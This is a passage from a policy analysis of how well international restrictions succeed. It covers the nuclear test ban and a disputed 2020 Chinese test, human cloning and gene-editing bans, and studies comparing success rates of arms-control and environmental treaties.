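On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Days later the energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then ordered his officials to draft proposals for possible preparations for Russian nuclear tests.

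Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In February 2026, American officials alleged that China had carried out a nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site on June 22, 2020, and put the magnitude of the event at about 2.75, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, describes it as a decoupled test.

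The monitoring system recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at that time. Its head, Robert Floyd (2026), explained that it can identify explosions of about 500 metric tons of TNT or more and that these events were far smaller. A common formula for tests in hard rock gives a sense of the difference:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A yield of 500 tons corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons if the device sat tightly against the rock. In a large enough cavity, a device more than a hundred times as powerful could in theory produce the same signal. The seismic record is therefore compatible with a tiny test, a larger one muffled by a cavity, or no nuclear test.

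Other evidence has not settled the matter. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that satellite images of the site were inconclusive. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a denial that cited Floyd's first statement, in which he reported no event that looked like a nuclear explosion. That statement is weak support for China's position because the system isn't designed to identify tests that small.

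Inspectors could do better by looking for radioactive traces at the site, but the treaty won't allow them in until it enters into force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's interview with Floyd, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). Until then, the governments could make their own arrangements. China has raised the idea of reciprocal visits to nuclear sites in talks with American officials, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which cites CNN.

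The moratorium still holds, at least as far as anyone can confirm. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), published in October, the group's head counted 188 signatures and no open violation, and called the treaty one of the most successful nonproliferation agreements of the nuclear age. Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reports that in November a Russian ambassador repeated that Moscow observes the moratorium but would respond if the United States tested. In September, North Korea rejected an international call to stop testing, according to CNA's *North Korea rejects call to halt nuclear tests* (2026), but its September 2017 test was still the last confirmed nuclear test by any country as of early December 2026.

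### Three aims, three scores

| Question | Less fallout | A slower arms race | Less proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Mostly. The three largest atmospheric testers joined in 1963; France and China refused. | Partly. The 1963 and 1974 limits took effect but allowed most weapons development. The complete ban is not in force. | Partly. Nearly every country signed the complete ban, but India, Pakistan and North Korea did not. |
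| Compliance | Yes, apart from leaks. | Apparently, though the United States disputes it for very small tests. | Apparently. North Korea, the main offender, was never bound. |
| Changed behavior | Yes, substantially. | Little before the 1990s, and somewhat since. | Probably a little. |
| Aim achieved | Largely. | No before the 1990s, and partly since, mostly for other reasons. | Partly, mostly for other reasons. |

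The early treaties failed to restrain the arms race. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, and both superpowers used underground tests to develop the smaller warheads that let one missile hit several targets. The partial ban may have made this easier by removing the fallout that had made the public object to testing. Arsenals have since shrunk to about 12,000 warheads worldwide, mostly because the Cold War ended.

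The complete ban makes it harder to develop new types of weapon with confidence, but it doesn't limit building more of an existing type. Officials in Washington are now worried about China's "rapidly expanding nuclear arsenal," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons program probably did more to limit proliferation than the test bans. A test ban can't stop a country from building a simple bomb. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa built six without an acknowledged test. Testing matters more for hydrogen bombs and for warheads small enough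 to fit on a missile, but North Korea pursued both regardless of the bans.

The complete ban is a success by the standard that Scharre and Lamberth use, because testing has almost entirely stopped since 1998, but it fails the formal test of whether the treaty took effect. The 1963 treaty is also hard to give a single verdict, because its preamble names both an end to radioactive contamination and an end to the arms race as goals. A forecaster should enter the result for the aim most similar to that of the new restriction. Entering all three as separate cases would triple the weight of a single history in which the same governments made the decisions.

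## Bans on human cloning

Nobody has verifiably produced a cloned human being, almost thirty years after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep. Governments that banned human cloning got the outcome they wanted, even though governments never agreed on a treaty and the United States still has no federal law against it. The case is hard to score because the outcome might have been the same without the bans, since cloning a person would be difficult and dangerous and few people want to do it.

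### One technique, two uses

To clone a mammal, scientists remove the chromosomes from an egg, insert the nucleus of a body cell from the donor, and stimulate the egg to divide. The resulting embryo has almost the same genes as the donor. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a womb in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, which supporters usually call therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo for about a week, then take stem cells from it, which destroys the embryo. They hoped to use these cells to study disease and to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept.

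Reproductive and research cloning begin with the same steps, so a legislature has to choose where to put the ban. It can forbid implanting a cloned embryo, which leaves research legal, or it can forbid creating one at all. People who think an embryo has the moral status of a person want the wider ban, since the narrow one lets scientists create embryos and then requires them to destroy them. They also argue that once laboratories have cloned embryos, the police can't reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. Supporters of research reply that the narrow ban already makes implantation a crime, and that the wider ban would also block possible treatments.

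Most of the political fight over cloning was about research. Hardly anyone in government defended reproductive cloning.

### Dolly and the European protocol

News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, broke in February 1997. Within two weeks, President Clinton had barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to refrain from it too. In June his bioethics commission judged the method unsafe and, mainly for that reason, recommended that Congress ban reproductive cloning for three to five years and then review the ban. A federation of American biology societies adopted its own five-year moratorium. Germany had already made human cloning a crime in 1990.

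The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) was the first binding international ban on human cloning. It prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being," living or dead, according to the Irish Times article *Protocol on human cloning*. Nineteen countries signed it in January 1998, when the Council, a human-rights organization, had 40 member countries. It entered into force in March 2001, and about two dozen countries have ratified it.

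Laurance noted in the *Independent* that the protocol still allowed scientists to clone cells for research. It lets each country define "human being," so it doesn't settle whether scientists may clone embryos. But the convention it belongs to forbids creating embryos for research, according to the extracts in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*. Britain, which wanted to keep that research legal, signed neither the protocol nor the convention.

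### How the UN treaty failed

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Every major government opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about whether a treaty should also ban research cloning. Costa Rica, with American support, proposed banning both, while Belgium proposed banning only reproductive cloning. In 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter for two years. The Assembly cut the delay to one year, but in November 2004 delegates gave up on a treaty and settled for a nonbinding declaration.

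The UN declaration asks countries to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Some delegates thought this wording left room for research, while others read it as a total ban. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 countries were absent, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, so 44 percent of the members voted for it.

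The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) summarizes how delegates explained their positions at the committee vote in February. Britain, China and Japan opposed reproductive cloning but voted against the declaration and said they would continue to allow research. Norway, whose law banned both types of cloning, also voted no because it saw no merit in a declaration without legal force. Singapore's delegate complained that countries seeking to ban useful medical research had "hijacked" a concern everyone shared.

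Supporters of a total ban on human cloning would not accept a narrower one, so there was no treaty, whereas the negotiators of the 1963 test ban saved theirs by leaving out underground tests. Even a narrower cloning treaty might have made little difference, since many of the countries able to clone a person were already banning it at home.

### A patchwork of national laws

| Country | Implanting a cloned embryo | Making one for research |
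|---|---|---|
| Germany | Crime under a 1990 law | Crime |
| Japan | Crime under a 2000 law | Allowed under strict conditions |
| Britain | Crime since 2001 | Allowed with a license |
| Canada | Crime since 2004 | Crime |
| China | Against health ministry rules since 2003; crime since 2021 | Allowed under regulation |
| United States | No federal law; some states ban it | No federal law; no federal money; some states ban it |

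Britain's 1990 statute on embryos defined them in terms of fertilization, so in November 2001 a court ruled that it didn't cover embryos made by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks of the ruling.

In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a ban on both types of cloning in 2001 and again in 2003. The Senate split between that bill and a narrower one, much as the UN did, and passed neither. Since 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has maintained that anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, which it has said it would refuse on safety grounds. Some legal scholars doubt that it has this power, and no court has ruled on the question.

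### The claims

People have made several claims about cloning humans. In 1978 the journalist David Rorvik published a book about a millionaire who had supposedly had himself cloned. A federal court later found the book to be a hoax. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never provided the DNA tests it promised. In 2009 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos made the still unconfirmed claim that he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women outside the United States, none of whom became pregnant.

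The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had taken stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that he had fabricated the results. A team in Oregon did take stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. Scientists can therefore get a cloned human embryo through its first week, but nobody has shown that one can develop to birth.

A DNA comparison with the donor would quickly settle any public claim of a cloned birth, but a family could keep a birth secret because the child would just look like a much younger twin of the donor. The lack of a verified birth therefore doesn't quite prove that no cloned child has been born, although a secret success seems unlikely given how badly cloning works in other primates.

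### Why has nobody cloned a person?

The most obvious explanation for why nobody is known to have cloned a human is that it is too hard and too dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, of which 29 produced embryos good enough to transfer. Primates proved harder still. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, using cells from a fetus, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. The team also transferred 181 embryos made with cells from an adult monkey to 42 surrogates. Twenty-two became pregnant and two gave birth, but both infants soon died.

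The adult result matters more here, because copying a living person would require starting from that person's cells. When an event does not occur in *n* independent tries, statisticians commonly put the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*, which here is 3/181, or 1.7 percent. Even at that rate, a cloner would need to transfer about 41 embryos to have a 50 percent chance of producing a surviving child. Transferring the 11 embryos that Zavos described would have given at most about a one-in-six chance. Human embryos might do better or worse than monkey embryos, but few doctors would be willing to repeat the monkey experiment with 42 women.

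The odds of successfully cloning a primate may be improving. In January 2024, scientists in China described a cloned rhesus monkey that had survived for more than two years. They had replaced the cells that would form the clone's placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo, and got one healthy animal from 11 transferred embryos. But they again used fetal cells, and a single survivor is weak evidence of the true success rate.

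Companies clone pet dogs for around $50,000 and have cloned champion polo ponies, despite many failed pregnancies. Human cloning could therefore be rare partly because few people would pay for it. Infertile couples have in vitro fertilization, donated sperm and eggs, and surrogacy, and most of them want a child rather than a copy of one parent. In Gallup polls since 2001, roughly 80 to 90 percent of Americans have called human cloning morally wrong. Researchers also lost interest after scientists learned in 2007 to turn human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, which gave them most of what they had wanted from research cloning.

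Low demand alone can't explain the apparent absence of human cloning, because one determined customer and one willing doctor would be enough to attempt it. Clonaid and Zavos both said they had volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering, though not cloning specifically, as a plausible but uninvestigated case of people forgoing a technology they had strong reasons to pursue.

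Professional norms probably kept the most capable scientists from trying to clone humans. Leading animal cloners, including Ian Wilmut of the Dolly team, argued publicly against it, and a scientist who tried it would have risked losing grants, colleagues and the chance to publish. As a result, the people who announced attempts had little of the necessary skill.

These explanations overlap with each other and with the effects of the bans. Scientists objected to human cloning largely because it was dangerous, and legislators relied on what scientists told them. The bans may have helped keep the success rate low by stopping fertility clinics from practicing the procedure.

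### What would tell the explanations apart

Neither China nor the United States has produced a credible attempt at human cloning despite having weak laws against it, which suggests that something besides criminal law was holding people back. China had the best primate cloners in the world, and until 2021 it had no specific criminal penalty for implanting a cloned human embryo. The United States has hundreds of fertility clinics and no federal ban. This evidence is limited, because Chinese health rules and the FDA's claim of authority over cloning could both have discouraged people.

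There is also some direct evidence that the law mattered. In 2001 FDA investigators visited a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia, and the group agreed not to attempt cloning in the United States. Zavos also said he had worked abroad. The rules seem to have moved these attempts abroad without ending them, but a project is less likely to succeed away from good clinics and equipment.

Better evidence would come from a change in one factor while the others stayed the same. If monkey cloning became about as safe as in vitro fertilization, and still nobody cloned a person in countries without a ban, low demand or professional norms would be the main explanation. If attempts began in those countries but not in countries with bans, the laws would explain more. Records of abandoned plans would also help, such as legal advice to clinics, letters from would-be customers and investors' reasons for refusing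 to fund them.

### Heritable genome editing

The closest available comparison is heritable genome editing, in which scientists change an embryo's DNA and the resulting child can pass the change on. Much of the same scientific community opposed using it to produce children, and many of the same countries prohibited it. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it and none that explicitly allowed it. But editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one, and editing has a larger potential market because it might prevent inherited disease.

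The prohibition held for about six years after the invention of CRISPR, a cheap tool that made editing embryos practical. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A court later revealed the birth of a third child. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

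China's rules in 2018 forbade what He Jiankui did but carried no specific criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally. China then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* describes. Japan's guidelines also prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no penalty. In July 2026 its parliament passed a law that punishes the practice with up to ten years in prison, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Basic research remains legal in Japan, though scientists must submit their plans and wait 60 days before starting.

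Entrepreneurs are now openly pursuing gene-edited babies. In August 2025 Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about a company that planned to work toward them, the first to say so publicly. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reported that by April 2026 that company and another, Bootstrap Bio, had shut down, while a third, Preventive, had raised $30 million. The founders blamed the closures on a quarrel and a lack of money, not the law. Tie has since started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. In September 2026 it was trying to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

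American law seems to constrain these companies. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending bills to stop the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Preventive has looked at the United Arab Emirates and other places where the rules may be looser, according to *Build-A-Baby* in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics. No company is known to have started such a pregnancy.

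The norm against editing embryos even in the laboratory is also weakening. In 2026 scientists at Columbia University reported using a more precise form of editing on human embryos they did not intend to implant. One researcher told Scientific American that the work might have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among American academic laboratories. Most of the embryos ended up with both edited and unedited cells. When the study appeared in *Nature* in September, its first author said many safety questions remained before any clinical use, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026).

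Other scientists have called for a formal pause, though none of their calls is binding. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) and two partner organizations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They repeated the call that November, when ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cited commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. In August 2026 Smith and Hunt renewed the call in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, arguing that there was little medical need, no proof of safety and no settled way to govern the technology.

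The comparison suggests that professional norms and rules without specific penalties can fail within a few years once a technique becomes easy and somebody wants to use it. It is weaker evidence about criminal bans, because the breach happened before China had one. People also see the two technologies differently. A doctor can present gene editing as a way to prevent disease, which is much harder to do with cloning.

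### The score for cloning bans

1. Adoption: partly. Dozens of countries banned reproductive cloning, including most of those with the skills to attempt it. The binding UN treaty failed, and the United States has no federal ban.
2. Compliance: apparently yes. Nobody has verified a birth or a pregnancy, and the attempts that people claimed were mostly in places where the law was unclear or absent. A secret breach would be hard to find.
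3. Changed behavior: probably a little for reproductive cloning. The FDA got one group to stop work in the United States, but the danger, the weak demand and the scientists' own objections would have prevented most attempts anyway. The wider bans had a clearer effect on research, which they made illegal in countries such as Germany and Canada.
4. Aim achieved: yes so far, with the bans deserving a small and uncertain share of the credit. The restrictions on heritable editing failed by the same standard, because three children were born despite them. A forecaster who counts cloning as a success should enter heritable editing as a separate case, since leaving it out would keep the success and drop the closely related failure.

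## Success rates across many agreements

Five famous cases can show how restrictions succeed or fail, but they are too few for a reliable base rate. Four research teams have assessed larger sets of agreements. Their results range from success in about 70 percent of cases to no measurable effect for most kinds of treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Miles and colleagues, in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), and Breitmeier, Young and Zürn, in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006), studied mostly environmental agreements. Hoffman and colleagues combined statistical studies of treaties on subjects from trade to torture in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022).

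| Researchers | Cases | What they assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Lamberth | 44 attempts at arms control, 41 with a known outcome | Whether states held back | At least partial success in 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Miles and colleagues | 37 parts or periods of 14 agreements | Whether the agreement changed behavior, and whether it did much to solve the problem | Changed behavior in 50%, helped significantly to solve the problem in 35% |
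| Breitmeier, Young and Zürn | 92 parts or periods of 23 agreements | How much the agreement contributed where the problem improved | Significant or very strong influence in 52% of improvements |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 53 treaties, covered by 82 statistical studies | The average effect on intended outcomes | Positive for trade and finance, no significant effect elsewhere |

### How often states held back

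Scharre and Lamberth count arms control as successful "when state behavior is restrained—in weapons development, quantity produced, deployment posture, or use." States can hold back without a treaty, so tacit understandings count, and a few violations don't make an agreement a failure. Each attempt gets a short verdict in words. The verdicts fall into five groups:

| Verdict | Attempts | Examples |
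|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Weapons in Antarctica, blinding lasers |
| Generally or largely successful | 9 | Biological weapons, nuclear tests, landmines |
| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons, missile exports |
| Failed, short-lived or collapsed | 12 | Crossbows, submarine warfare, the size of navies |
| Unknown | 3 | Ancient bans on poisoned arrows, concealed weapons and fire-tipped weapons |

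Excluding the three attempts with unknown outcomes, 29 of 41 attempts, or 71 percent, were at least partly successful. The top group alone accounts for 39 percent. The 12 failures include two treaties that lasted about thirty years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defenses, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. Scharre and Lamberth describe both as succeeding during the Cold War and collapsing afterward. If thirty years is long enough to count as success, the total rises to 31 of 41, or 76 percent.

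The success rate also varies by period. Before 1945, 8 of the 16 attempts with known outcomes succeeded, compared with 21 of 25 since. But some of the postwar successes banned things few governments were about to do, such as putting nuclear weapons on the seabed. Scharre and Lamberth observe that bans on arming new places, such as Antarctica and the Moon, worked only where weapons had little military value.

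The 41 attempts are also not independent trials. Poison and chemical weapons have six rows in the table, beginning with a 1675 agreement against poisoned bullets, while five agreements on the American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals share one row. The Outer Space Treaty has two rows. Giving each nuclear agreement its own row and merging the two space rows would change the success rate only slightly, to 73 percent. The cases would still overlap heavily, because the same few governments made most of the decisions.

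The biggest weakness of the 71 percent figure is that restraint counts as success whatever caused it. The table doesn't distinguish a government that never wanted a weapon from one that gave it up because of a treaty. The standard for success is also low. The Biological Weapons Convention is rated "generally successful, with some exceptions," although one of the exceptions was the largest biological weapons program in history. On the four-question score, the convention failed on compliance and on its stated aim.

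### Agreements that have weakened or ended since 2022

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, as Wan, Tefera and colleagues report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. On-site inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023.

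Five countries near Russia have left the landmine treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Ukraine told the United Nations in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. Scharre and Lamberth note that Finland and Ukraine had suggested as early as 2014 that they might withdraw. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so.

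These withdrawals were lawful, so a count of compliance would miss them, but they happened where the weapons were most likely to be useful. Scharre and Lamberth had suggested that many countries joined after the Cold War because they thought they were giving up weapons they weren't using.

The count lists the ABM and INF treaties as collapsed, and by the same standard the row for American and Russian nuclear arsenals now belongs with them. That leaves 28 successes in 41, or 68 percent. Moving the landmine and cluster-munition treaties as well would leave 26, or 63 percent, but this seems too harsh for now. About 160 countries still belong to the landmine treaty, and by 2022 its members had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The cluster-munition ban has done less, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war,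 but as of 2022 no member of the ban had used them.

The success rate of restrictions depends on how long they must last to count as successes. The arms-control table includes seven treaties between Washington and Moscow: ABM, INF and five that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Several restrained the two rivals for a decade or more, but none is in force today. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Thirty years of restraint could still be very valuable if the danger is temporary or if people use the time to reduce it.

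A newer database, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, covers 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Wan and colleagues sorted them by how much oversight they provide. Agreements in the top category let an independent body check what states report. Those in the second require only self-reporting, and those in the third provide only for consultation. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

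This analysis came out of a two-day research workshop in April 2026. It classifies the agreements' provisions, not their outcomes, so it can't supply a success rate. It does suggest that the postwar record may be too optimistic a guide to the 2020s, since governments reached many of the best-verified agreements in unusual political conditions at the end of the Cold War. The INF Treaty and New START both ended despite good verification.

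### How often agreements made the difference

Miles and colleagues asked coders to estimate the effects of agreements. Of the 14 agreements they started with, 12 concerned the environment, one satellite communications, and one nuclear nonproliferation. They split these into components, and into periods before and after major changes, to get 44 cases, of which 37 had enough data to assess effectiveness.

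The researchers wrote case studies and then scored each case on a set of scales. To judge behavior, coders compared what the parties did with what they would probably have done without the agreement. To judge problem-solving, coders placed the result on a scale from the likely outcome without the agreement to the collective optimum. Helm and Sprinz used the same two reference points but calculated the position on the scale, whereas these coders chose it.

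Young reports that, by this method, half of the cases changed behavior and 35 percent played a significant role in solving the problem. The uncertainty is large. If the 37 cases were independent draws from a larger population, the 95 percent interval around the 35 percent would run from about 22 to 51 percent. The true interval is wider because many of the cases belong to the same agreement and so aren't independent. The odds of a substantial improvement in behavior also vary widely, from 19 to 1 in favor under the easiest conditions to 8 to 1 against under the hardest.

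For their 2006 book, Breitmeier, Young and Zürn built a larger collection, the International Regimes Database. It covers 23 environmental agreements, which they divided into 92 elements. Two experts, usually one with a background in political science and one in law, independently coded 80 of the elements, and a single expert coded the other 12. This produced 172 sets of answers to more than 200 questions. The 172 "cases" in summaries of this work are these sets of answers, so most elements are counted twice.

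The headline figure of 52 percent is easy to mistake for a success rate. The researchers first looked for cases in which the problem had improved slightly or considerably. Among those, the agreement had a significant or very strong influence 52 percent of the time. The success rate over all cases is therefore

share of cases that improved because of the agreement = share that improved × 0.52

If the problem improved in 60 percent of cases (an invented figure), the result would be 31 percent. It could reach 52 percent only if the problem improved in every case. The calculation also leaves out agreements that kept a problem from getting worse. That omission would be serious for any restriction on a technology whose main harms haven't happened yet, because the best such a restriction could do is prevent change.

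Experts credited agreements more often when the improvement was large. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) report in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* that where problems improved considerably under agreements that required consensus, experts judged the agreement's influence very strong in 26 percent of cases and significant in another 44 percent. They also found 80 instances in which states met or exceeded an agreement's requirements, and the agreement had a large effect on behavior in 52 of these (65 percent). In the other 28, then, the agreement had less effect, and in some it may have had none.

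In the same article, Breitmeier and colleagues put both collections on a common scale, where 0 means that every case got the lowest possible score and 1 that every case got the highest. The database averaged 0.79 for compliance and 0.63 for improvement in the problem. The 2002 project averaged 0.66 for changed behavior and 0.46 for problem-solving. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since compliance is easier to achieve than changed behavior, and only the 2002 project measured results against the collective optimum. The database also seems to contain easier problems. Its cases scored lower for conflict between the parties' interests, and this does not appear to result from different coding, because the projects' conflict scores did not differ systematically for agreements that both had coded.

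The two projects' experts disagreed about some of the same agreements when they rated whether power favored the countries pushing for action. When their ratings differed, the database's coders rated those countries' position as stronger about 70 percent of the time. Such judgments require interpretation, so a rate built from them partly reflects how the coders tend to judge. The two collections also share many cases, including the ozone agreements, whaling, trade in endangered species, oil pollution and European air pollution, so their broad agreement is only partly independent confirmation.

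Neither collection is much help in predicting which agreements will collapse. Breitmeier and colleagues' model of changes over time predicted fairly well which agreements would become more effective, but it missed every case of decline.

### What the statistical studies found

Hoffman and colleagues used measured outcomes instead of expert judgments. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, team member Mathieu Poirier explained that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that estimated the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis.

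The team found consistent benefits from trade and finance treaties, but no significant effect in the intended direction from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan they published beforehand, already included a comparison by subject, so they did not single out trade after seeing the results.

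The finding is much less informative about arms control than about trade. Of the 53 treaties, 20 concerned trade or finance and five the environment, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. The other 28 covered human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. The five environmental treaties are also a very small sample, since Breitmeier and colleagues mention a UN register of 272 environmental treaties and related instruments.

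The choice of outcomes also favored trade agreements. The published plan was for a review of effects on health and its social causes, and its examples of possible outcomes were economic growth, health and trade flows. These measures suit trade agreements, but they seem less likely to show whether a ban on blinding lasers succeeded.

Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted these different outcomes to Z-statistics to compare them. A Z-statistic is normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. It therefore shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance rather than how large it is. If a treaty reduces some harm by 10 percent and the standard error is 5 points, Z is 2, which is just enough to count as significant by the usual standard. If the standard error is 10 points,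 the same reduction has a Z of 1 and is not significant. Economists studying trade can often use thousands of yearly records for pairs of countries, while researchers studying a weapons treaty may have a handful of countries and a few events.

A study can easily miss a worthwhile effect. Suppose a treaty reduces a harm by 20 percent, and a study estimates the reduction with a standard error of 15 percentage points. Such a study will find a statistically significant effect only about a quarter of the time. Combining studies helps, but the uncertainty stays large if the studies are few or measure different things.

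A forecaster also can't work out from an average effect how many treaties succeeded. If a third of treaties cut the harm they targeted by 30 percent, a third did nothing and a third increased it by 30 percent, the average effect would be zero and the success rate would be one in three. Some of the estimated effects were in fact harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labor. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

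This may be right, but other explanations are possible. Every member of the UN except the United States has joined the children's convention, so researchers have almost no outsiders to compare its members with. Human-rights records may also look worse because monitors have raised their standards over time, as the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014. When he allowed for this, countries that had ratified the Convention Against Torture tended to have better human-rights records. The review also covered conflicting studies of that treaty. One found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that they became more likely to.

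Most comparisons between members and non-members are also limited because a treaty may change the behavior of countries that never joined. The United States stayed out of the cluster-munitions ban but changed its own policy partly because of it. India and Pakistan have not signed the complete test ban, but neither has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. If a treaty restrains members and outsiders equally, comparing them will show no effect.

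Poirier and Hoffman concede some of this when they write that many treaties have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied." The title of their summary, that most existing treaties do not work, is a stronger claim. The study is still a useful warning against assuming that treaties usually have large effects on their members, particularly in human rights, where much of the evidence is discouraging. But it provides little evidence about security treaties, so it doesn't justify setting the success rate of arms control near zero.

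### Why the rates disagree

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about nearly the same European air pollution agreement. Helm and Sprinz used expert estimates and credited the European sulfur regime with 39 percent of the possible improvement. Ringquist and Kostadinova analyzed emissions statistically in 2005 and found that the Helsinki Protocol itself had no discernible effect, although the countries that ratified it had cut their emissions significantly.

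These findings are compatible. Ringquist and Kostadinova asked what ratification added, which was little if governments had expected to make the cuts anyway. Helm and Sprinz asked about the effect of the whole regime, including its scientific work and its influence on countries that hadn't ratified, such as Britain. Britain's extra cut would make the protocol look less effective in a comparison between countries inside and outside it.

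Someone deciding whether the world should have a restriction needs to know its effect on everyone, which Helm and Sprinz tried to estimate. The effect of ratification matters more to someone deciding whether to try to persuade one more country to sign.

The arms-control rate differs from the environmental ones partly because it counts all observed restraint, while they count only changes credited to an agreement. In the International Regimes Database, agreements had a large effect on behavior in 65 percent of the instances in which states complied. If agreements were responsible for the same share of restraint in arms control, the rate there would fall from 71 percent to roughly 46 percent (0.71 × 0.65). This is close to the 50 percent of cases in which Miles and colleagues found changed behavior. The match could be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that weapons treaties and environmental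 treaties cause the same share of compliance. But it suggests that the experts disagree less about how much agreements achieve than their headline figures imply.

The researchers' backgrounds may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Young observes that political scientists, who mostly write detailed case studies, tend to find that environmental agreements matter, while economists, who mostly use quantitative methods, tend to doubt it. He suggests that this partly reflects each discipline's attitude to government. The methods also contribute to the difference. Detailed case studies may give a treaty too much credit because officials cite it as the reason for what they did, while statistical studies may understate its effect if they require a clear difference between members and non-members.

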